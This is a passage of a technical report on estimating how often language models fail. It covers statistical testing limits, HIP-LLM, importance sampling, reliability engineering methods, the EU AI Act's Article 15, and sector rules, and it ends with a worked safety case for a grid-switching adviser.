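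A non-AI check is often simpler than the task it checks. Finding a good switching plan is hard, but the overload check described earlier only has to test a proposed one. Engineers can verify such a check and let it override the model, as with the simple controllers for aircraft. But the check and the model must not share a cause of failure, such as corrupted telemetry. A shared cause can affect people too, as when one blackout sent questions from hundreds of robotaxis to the same remote staff.

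Designers can count joint failures to measure how much protection a check adds. Suppose the grid adviser gives dangerous advice in 100 of 2,000 test cases, and the check makes errors in 40. If the failures were independent, they would coincide in about 2 cases (100 × 40 / 2,000). If they coincide in 20, dangerous advice gets past the check in 1% of cases, not 0.1%. Designers should include plenty of storms and sensor faults in the test, and report those results separately from results for ordinary days.

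## Estimating how often a language model fails

A test of 2,000 cases can show that the grid adviser gives dangerous advice 1% of the time. Safety standards often require failure rates thousands or millions of times lower, and 2,000 cases are too few to measure rates that low.

### Targets and the 3/*n* rule

The usual target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is per hour for a function that runs continuously, and per demand for one that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown.

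How much testing would show that a system meets such a limit? Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting e<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.05 gives *np* = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the failure rate is below roughly

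3/*n*.

The same formula works for hours of continuous operation.

| Target | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in a million | 3 million (340 years) | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
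| Loss of an aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) | – | – |

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to reach the original bound. If engineers fix the fault, the system has changed, and strictly speaking they have to restart the test.

Running many copies of a language model at once makes testing faster, but each trial still needs a realistic input and a reliable way to judge the answer. For the grid adviser, an engineer might have to read every switching plan.

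### Why testing alone is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish the low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, still require excessive testing.

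Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A simple version of their argument starts with an engineer who considers every success rate *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of *N* successes in a row is *θ*<sup>*N*</sup>, which averages 1/(*N* + 1) over all values of *θ*. The chance of *N* + *n* successes in a row is 1/(*N* + *n* + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the two gives the chance that the next *n* trials succeed, given that the first *N* did:

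(*N* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1).

When *n* equals *N*, this probability is about one half. After 1,000 successful trials, there is therefore only about an even chance that the next 1,000 will all succeed. A stronger conclusion requires a strong belief in the system before testing, and that belief needs separate evidence.

Regulated industries respond partly by claiming lower reliability for each component. A protection system that is allowed to fail on one demand in 10,000 needs 30,000 test demands without a failure, which is feasible. IEC 61508 and standards for aviation software also prescribe how engineers must develop and check software, with stricter methods where failures would do more harm. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

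But modest failure rates can still be worth measuring. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be measured in at least some useful cases, though probably not in enough for standards to require it. Engineers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. This matters more for language models, because they have no full specification for reviewers to check.

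### Errors over many steps

A failure rate that sounds low for one step can be high for a whole task. As in the disk puzzle, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without an error. The same calculation gives these figures for other success rates:

| Success per step | No errors in 10 steps | No errors in 100 steps | No errors in 1,000 steps | Failure-free trials needed to show it |
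|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 300,000 |

The table assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

### The operational profile

A failure rate also depends on what people ask the system to do. An operational profile describes the inputs a system will receive in use and how often each will occur. Reliability engineers have used these profiles since at least the early 1990s, but benchmark scores for language models usually don't take them into account.

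Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how much the mix can matter. They tested models on two sets of reading questions: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no answers, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. They reported that GPT-4o got 90.9% of BoolQ and 55.2% of RACE-H right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. Weighting these scores by three possible profiles gives:

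| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The models are almost equal for one user and far apart for another, although neither model has changed.

An average over the profile can also hide the conditions that matter most. Suppose the grid adviser fails on 0.1% of questions in ordinary weather and 10% during storms, and storms account for 1% of questions. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, but half the failures occur in storms. A storm may also change the profile, because operators ask more questions when lines are down. (No profile covers an attacker, who chooses the inputs.)

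### How HIP-LLM produces a range

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built operational profiles into a method called HIP-LLM. They released it in November 2025, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published a revised version in the journal *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in 2026. It works as follows:

1. **Group the tasks.** The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not for other domains.
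2. **Test the model.** In each subdomain, the assessor records *C* correct answers out of *N*.
3. **Combine the results with earlier beliefs.** In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what the assessor believed before the test. Here the prior has an expected success rate *μ* and a weight *ν*, measured in imaginary test results.
4. **Repeat for a range of priors.** The assessor gives ranges instead of exact values, and the software reports the lowest and highest resulting estimates.
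5. **Apply the operational profile.** The software weights the subdomains by how often their tasks occur, then does the same for the domains.
6. **Look ahead.** If the overall success rate is *p*, the chance of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

For fixed values of *μ* and *ν*, the updated estimate for a subdomain is

(*C* + *μν*)/(*N* + *ν*).

The full method treats *μ* and *ν* as uncertain and infers them from the results in all the subdomains of a domain, so the estimate for a subdomain with few results also uses results from the others.

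One of the researchers' examples is an assessor who expects a success rate of 80–90% and gives this belief the weight of 30–100 observations. The formula then gives these ranges for some invented test results:

| Test result | Success rate in the test | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 right | 90% | 82–90% |
| 900 of 1,000 right | 90% | 89–90% |
| 14 of 20 right | 70% | 76–87% |
| 700 of 1,000 right | 70% | 70–72% |

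More data narrows the range and reduces the influence of the prior. In the third row, the test was small and the assessor was too optimistic, so the whole range lies above the rate observed in the test. The range covers only the priors that the assessor allowed, so for a critical system these need to include pessimistic ones.

### What the HIP-LLM experiments found

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks and the two sets of reading questions. They had no data on real use, so they weighted each benchmark by its size, and they warn against treating these weights as a realistic profile of use. Each model's estimated chance of success on its next task was about 80–87%, with Sonnet 4.5 highest. Even at 87%, the chance of ten successes in a row is 25%.

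The 2025 version ranks GPT-4o second overall, but the accuracies and weights it reports would give the model a score of about 68% and put it last. The low RACE-H score causes the difference, so the table of profiles above is more useful as an example of the method than as a description of GPT-4o.

In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, the researchers compared HIP-LLM with simpler Bayesian methods. With 1,900 simulated results and weights based on benchmark size, HIP-LLM's central estimates were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points too low, and the estimate from a standard method with a neutral prior was 1.3 points too low. Using the true profile reduced the errors to 0.4 to 1.2 points for HIP-LLM and 0.8 points for the standard method. HIP-LLM's advantage was therefore in showing how far the answer depended on the prior, not in accuracy. Some results reported for a larger sample can't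 be right, because the central estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals.

HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so that one result does not affect the next. The researchers therefore exclude agents and long conversations. They let the assessor decide what counts as a failure. When they allowed three attempts at each problem instead of one, Sonnet 4.5's success rate on one coding benchmark rose from 47.1% to 49.4%.

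### Measuring "five nines"

Engineers call 99.999% reliability "five nines". Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random trials. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number of trials by testing more often where failures are likely.

The Carnegie Mellon University team turned school mathematics problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Each of the nine templates produced about 100,000 problems with known answers. The researchers tested three small models, taking a majority vote among up to 24 answers to each problem.

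The failures clustered around particular values. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35, because the model miscalculated 35 × 43. Voting removed the occasional errors but left these repeated ones, as it did in the experiments with several programs.

The method uses this pattern in three steps:

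1. Test the model on evenly chosen problems and record which values appear in the failures.
2. Make those values more likely in the next sample, and repeat for ten rounds.
3. Estimate the failure rate from the adjusted samples, giving each failure a weight of *P*/*Q*. Here *P* is the problem's ordinary probability and *Q* is its probability under the adjusted sampling.

The weights correct for the deliberate search for failures. Suppose 1% of maintenance notes use an old numbering scheme, and the grid adviser misreads 10% of those and no others. Its true failure rate is then 0.1%. The table compares ordinary sampling with sampling in which half the notes use the old scheme.

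| | Ordinary sampling | Adjusted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Notes tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Notes with the old scheme | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 10 | 500 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 |
| Estimated failure rate | 10/10,000 = 0.1% | 500 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.1% |
| Standard error, relative to the estimate | 32% | 4% |

Ordinary sampling would need about 50 times as many notes to be equally precise.

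The team's largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes per problem. With four votes, the saving on that template almost disappeared. No other combination of model and template reached a factor of 18, and for many the saving was less than a factor of three. The reported savings are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers selected the best sample sizes afterwards and kept only settings whose confidence intervals had proved accurate. They could check the intervals because they already had a very precise estimate of the true rate.

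Most of the measured failure rates were well above the five-nines level. On one template, they were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An ordinary benchmark would not show these differences, because all three models would score almost 100%. Where a model had no failures in a million trials, the upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053%. This follows from the 3/*n* rule, with 5.3 in place of 3 because the confidence level was stricter. That limit would meet the five-nines target, but the trials reused a stored pool of answers, so they were not a million independent tests.

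### What the estimate depends on

The weighted estimate is valid only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. Kim, Gu and colleagues ensured this by drawing 10–50% of the final sample from the original distribution. However, the sample can still miss rare failures. Suppose one input in 100,000 always causes a failure and has nothing in common with the known failures. That input alone would account for the entire failure rate that five-nines reliability allows, yet 1,000 samples from the original distribution would have only a 1% chance of including it. If the sample missed it, the estimated failure rate would be too low, and the confidence interval would not reflect the error.

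The original distribution must also match the operational profile. The team gave every problem in a template the same probability, but real users would pose some problems more often than others. For the grid adviser, someone would have to know what share of the notes use the old numbering scheme, because doubling that share would double the failure rate.

Adjusted sampling is efficient when failures cluster. It can still give a correct estimate when they are spread widely, but it saves almost nothing. Finally, the tester needs correct answers for many inputs. Software can supply these for arithmetic, and perhaps for line numbers in a note, but not for a diagnosis of a damaged grid.

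### Four methods from reliability engineering

Sampling is only one part of a reliability programme. Pan and colleagues describe how established methods could apply to AI systems, including these four:

| Method | Conventional use | Use with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | List how each part can fail, with causes, warning signs and controls | Include memory, tools, permissions, human review and links between agents |
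| Accelerated testing | Use heat or heavy loads to bring on failures sooner | Run many more tasks, corrupt the inputs or make tools fail |
| Failure reporting, analysis and corrective action (FRACAS) | Record each failure, find its cause and check the repair | Also record the model version, the tools and the amount of use |
| Reliability growth | Track whether repairs make failures rarer | Treat retraining, a new prompt or tighter permissions as a repair |

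FMEA is useful because some failures arise between components. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed on its own. An FMEA could list "outdated procedure" as a failure mode, with the document's date as the warning sign and an automatic date check as the control.

Accelerated tests are harder to interpret for language models than for hardware. Engineers have formulas that convert an electronic part's lifetime at high temperature into its lifetime at room temperature. They have no such formula for converting a language model's failure rate on corrupted notes into its failure rate on ordinary work. Testers can use the *P*/*Q* weights to convert the rate if they know how common each kind of input is. Otherwise, they can use an accelerated test to find faults and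 check that the fallback works, but not to estimate how often failures will occur in use.

### Why a count of failures needs a mileage

Like the list of Waymo's construction-zone entries, incident records give no failure rate without a measure of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from companies testing automated cars on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The reports include disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode and need not involve a crash.

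| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope | Standard error, with extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in fewer than 100,000 miles.

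The slope is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. Waymo's slope of −0.021 corresponds to a fall of about 2% a month, or 40% over two years. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events occur independently at a steady or smoothly changing rate. Under this model, the slope's standard error is 0.011. The slope is nearly twice that size, which is weak evidence of a real improvement.

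But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as the Poisson model predicts, perhaps because of changes in routes or in the fleet. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, the ratio of observed to expected variation, which raised it to 0.016. With this correction, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.052 to +0.010. Over two years, that corresponds to anything from a 70% fall in the rate to a 28% rise. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the same correction.

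Even a clear fall in disengagements is incomplete evidence of safety. The count leaves out dangerous behaviour if the test driver did not take over. It could also fall because drivers became more willing to let the car continue.

A language-model agent's exposure could be measured in hours of work or tool calls. Pan and colleagues found no public collection of field records that links agents' failures to exposure and model version. Without one, operators can describe what went wrong but can't tell whether new versions fail less often.

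### When an update voids the evidence

Model updates are probably the hardest obstacle to measuring a language model's reliability. Suppose the grid operator has recorded 30,000 tasks without a dangerous failure, enough to support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such failures. If the developer then replaces the model, the operator must, strictly, start counting again from zero. If updates arrive every few months, the operator may never finish testing one model before the next replaces it.

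Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair, in which engineers record the exact configuration, retest the parts the change affects, and compare failure rates before and after. This works well for a change to one tool but less well for retraining. Retraining can alter the model's behaviour on any input, so engineers can't know in advance which parts to retest.

Another option is to count the old results at a reduced weight. A Bayesian method such as HIP-LLM can include them in the prior and use a range of priors to express doubt about their relevance. If the operator thinks each old result is worth between 1% and 50% of a new one, the 30,000 tasks count as 300 to 15,000. The 3/*n* rule then gives a limit between 0.02% and 1%. This wide range reflects the operator's doubt, but it comes almost entirely from their judgement about the update.

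New tests can reduce that doubt. Suppose the operator believes there is a 10% chance that the update made the adviser worse. If "worse" means failing on 1% of tasks, 300 new tasks without a failure reduce that chance to about 0.5%. If it means failing on 1 task in 10,000, the same result reduces the chance only to 9.7%. A short test after each update can catch a large decline but provides little evidence about a small one, which could still push the failure rate above the limit for a critical system.

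### Estimates for separate situations

Operators could also divide the evidence by situation and concentrate new tests on the situations with the least. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) did this in *CUBICS* for an image detector in driving scenes. Their method estimates the success rate in each situation as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), with an uncertainty of 2/(trials + 2).

| Situation | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
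|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise, but the rate in fog is much lower and is based on only 22 pedestrians. An engineer could collect more foggy images or keep the car off the road in fog. When the situation is uncertain, the software divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probability. If rain is 80% likely, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

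Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS gives all past evidence equal weight, so old results can make it overconfident after the detector changes. An operator would have to discount or reset the counts for each new version. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data.

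Situations are also harder to define when a model's input is text. For the grid adviser, the operator could define them using facts from outside the model, such as the weather and the number of missing sensor readings, but these would miss some differences that matter, such as an unusually worded maintenance note.

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs addresses a different problem. It can reveal that old test results no longer fit current conditions. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) simulated a convoy of automated vehicles that read traffic signs. A tool called SafeML compared camera images with the training data and passed the result to a model of the convoy's overall risk. If an image differed too much, the vehicles switched to a simpler form of cruise control. But if the developer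 updates the model while the inputs stay the same, the comparison would not be expected to raise an alarm.

After an update, the operator can still use the old test inputs by running the new model on all 30,000 and comparing its commands with the old model's. If 98% are identical, the earlier judgements still apply to them, and engineers need to check only the other 600. This works for commands in a fixed format, but not for free text, which is rarely identical twice. It is also harder for an agent that acts over many steps, because once the new version takes a different action, the stored record no longer shows what would have happened next.

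## What the EU AI Act and safety regulators require

Lawmakers and regulators decide how safe a critical system has to be. In the European Union, the main rule on robustness is Article 15 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose requirements depend on how risky an AI system is. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### Which systems are high-risk

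An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the product route, which covers AI that is a safety component of a product or is itself a regulated product, such as breast-screening software, which is a medical device. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include acting as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

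Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles, which have their own approval systems. The European Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

It is less clear whether the grid adviser would be high-risk. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An adviser that might recommend energizing a line while a crew is working on it seems to qualify. But the preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't needed to run it, such as water-pressure monitors. An adviser on switching plans fits that description less well. The Act also exempts AI that does only narrow or preparatory work and doesn't materially influence a decision, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a system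 built to influence switching decisions.

The system's "provider" must comply with Article 15. An operator that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk switching adviser becomes a provider, so it must meet those requirements with a model it didn't train and can't inspect.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text, which comes to this:

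| Paragraph | Requirement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, kept up throughout the system's life | What level is appropriate |
| 2 | The Commission encourages benchmarks and methods of measurement | Who produces them, and when |
| 3 | The instructions for use state the system's accuracy and the metrics used | Which metrics, and under what conditions |
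| 4 | The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in itself or its surroundings | Whether it needs a fallback |
| 5 | The system resists outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | How strong an attack it must resist |

Paragraph 4 comes closest to requiring graceful degradation. It mentions "backup or fail-safe plans", but only as something a provider *may* use to achieve robustness, and a provider could comply on paper with a poor one. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, the fail-safe plan for Waymo's cars was to stop and wait for help. The paragraph does require resilience to faults that arise from interaction with people and other systems, so a provider who took it seriously would have to consider what happens when many cars call the same staff at once. It also names redundancy as a technique without requiring the redundant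 parts to fail independently, so three copies of one language model might count. For systems that continue to learn in use, providers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

Paragraph 5 lists attacks that a provider should address "where appropriate", including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The list does not name prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive, and an injected maintenance note is an input designed to make the model go wrong. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers insiders. It refers to "unauthorised third parties", which fits a hacker better than a grid operator's employee who misuses their permission to write notes.

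Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the matching ones for general-purpose models. One difficulty is that the Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in paragraph 1 but requires systems to be as resilient "as possible" in paragraph 4, and these levels can differ greatly. A second power-flow program or a larger night shift would nearly always make the grid adviser a little more resilient, so "as possible" can't mean everything that is physically possible, and the Act gives no rule for deciding how much resilience is enough.

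### Accuracy figures without calibrated confidence

No article of the Act requires a system to report its confidence, let alone confidence that matches how often it is right. Article 15(3) requires only an accuracy figure. Model B in the first section of this report was right on 70% of cases but gave 90% confidence to every wrong answer. Its provider could comply with Article 15(3) by stating the 70% figure in the manual.

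Articles 13 and 14 help a little. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy and, where applicable, to help users interpret the outputs. If the grid adviser fails on 0.2% of questions overall and 10% during storms, a provider who has measured the difference should disclose it. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to guard against relying on it too much and to stop it in a safe state. Calibrated confidence would serve both purposes. Providers can currently leave it out, but the Commission could include calibration among the "other relevant performance metrics" in Article 15(2).

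### New dates and missing standards

Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and replacing the underlying language model would be hard to present as a minor change.

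The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, each provider has to make its own case that its system's level of robustness is appropriate. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that AI is hard to standardize because its behaviour is partly random and depends on data, and because methods for evaluating it are immature.

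The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. By October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one published harmonised standard, which covers providers' quality management.

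The standards for Article 15 are further behind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the ten areas for which it requested standards. In November 2025 the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework", according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. The portal's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), issued in July 2026, lists part 2 as covering transparency instead. Work on a separate accuracy standard began on 4 August 2026, two days after the original deadline for complying with Article 15, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* project page of DIN, the German standards institute. For robustness, DIN gives the same starting date and lists no draft.

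Cybersecurity is the most advanced of the three. Its draft standard went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The standard's stated aim is to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability, which is the kind of test needed to judge whether a measure is "appropriate". On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

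Even the finished standards may not specify the minimum accuracy a grid operator is looking for. The accuracy standard will set out concepts, requirements and guidance, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector. A standard that covers both recruiters and power companies can specify how to measure and report accuracy, but it can hardly set a minimum level that suits both.

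### Aviation, road, industrial and nuclear rules

Sector bodies know their own hazards and can be more specific. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal adapts the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation, starting with machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them and leaving more autonomous systems for later. Aviation software developers normally trace every requirement to the code that implements it. For learned components, EASA instead asks in its guidance for "learning assurance", or evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model. The detector of "No Entry" signs described earlier suits this approach because its developers choose the training images and know exactly where aircraft will use it. A company that buys access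 to a language model could supply little of that evidence.

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification that ranks below a full international standard. It extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Many failures of learned components are of the second kind. When Waymo's cars failed to recognize closed ramps in Phoenix, the reported cause was the software's performance, not a broken part. Carmakers use the specification voluntarily, but a regulator can act on results regardless of the process a company followed, as California's did with Waymo.

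In industry, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more flexible and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. They can't yet identify such methods for Class III. The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that could only affect one indirectly. A small collision-avoidance network might be in Class II, while a general-purpose language model looks like Class III today, so its designers would have to keep it out of the safety function. The report sets no requirements, and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which is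 to give fuller specifications, was still in development according to Portail Qualité's July 2026 list.

The UK's nuclear regulator commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to write *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026). The report recommends analysing the hazards of the whole "AI-modulated system", including its operators, before those of the AI component. If a system keeps learning during operation, its developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases and mostly assumes models that stay fixed after training. It also notes that many proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where people may have a better chance to check the output before anyone relies on it. There is a risk that code written by language models will enter a plant unnoticed, because commercial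 products will increasingly contain it.

Although these documents use different terms, they all allow engineers to use AI if the engineers can produce evidence suited to the task. None of them offers a simple way to get a language model approved.

### Language models in industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the bluntest official advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as those in a dam or a water-treatment works.

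The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but false information. The document is guidance, so it creates no legal duty of its own.

The agencies' guidance does not exclude language models from these industries. The agencies divide a plant's computers into levels, from sensors and controllers at the bottom to business networks at the top. They find predictive machine learning mostly in the lower levels and language models in the business levels, possibly working on data exported from the plant. They also accept AI recommendations that support an operator's decisions. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in. A hijacked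 model could still mislead people, but it would have no such connection through which to reach the controls.

The guidance is more specific than Article 15 about graceful degradation. It says operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which they return to non-AI systems, and ensure that any process run by AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They should also update their safety procedures to cover the new ways the system can fail and how to bypass the AI. Manual control works as a fallback only if people can still do it, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill. It suggests training them to check AI outputs against other sensors, or against what they can see, hear and feel.

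CISA also asks operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real problems. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an AI monitor detects 99% of such hours but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. Over 1,000 hours, it will raise about one true alarm and ten false ones. When ten alarms in eleven are false, operators may start to ignore them all, as clinicians in Nairobi did when their tool warned them too often.

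### A safety case for the grid adviser

When a rule requires "appropriate" safety, someone has to argue that a particular system meets that standard. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

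Here is a small one for the grid adviser, with invented figures. The adviser makes 2,000 recommendations a year, and each goes through the overload check described earlier.

**Claim.** On ordinary days, commands based on the adviser's recommendations will overload a line no more than once in five years on average.

**Evidence.**

1. In 2,000 realistic test cases, the adviser proposed an overload 10 times. At 95% confidence, its true rate is below about 0.85%.
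2. Engineers collected 300 of the adviser's own overloading plans, mostly from harder tests, and the check blocked all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, it misses fewer than 1% of such plans.
3. A formal proof shows that no command reaches a breaker without passing the check.

**Argument.** An overload requires the adviser to propose one and the check to miss it. The probability is at most 0.85% × 1%, or 0.0085% per recommendation. With 2,000 recommendations a year, that is about one overload in six years. The calculation doesn't assume that the adviser and the check fail independently, because engineers measured the check on the adviser's own mistakes. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

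Several doubts remain. The check might miss a larger share of the plans that arise on ordinary days than of those from the harder tests. Wrong telemetry could cause the adviser and the check to fail together. The operator might read the adviser's written explanation and open a breaker by hand, bypassing the check. The claim covers only overloads, so the danger to repair crews needs a separate argument.

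The safety case no longer holds if the developer changes the model, if engineers change the prompt or the tools, or if the grid gains lines that the check doesn't know about. It also doesn't apply in a storm that cuts off sensor readings, so the system has to switch to its reduced mode. The operator can count blocked plans to help detect whether the first piece of evidence has gone out of date. At a true rate of 0.85%, the check would block about 17 plans a year. Thirty or more would be very unlikely by chance and should reopen the case.

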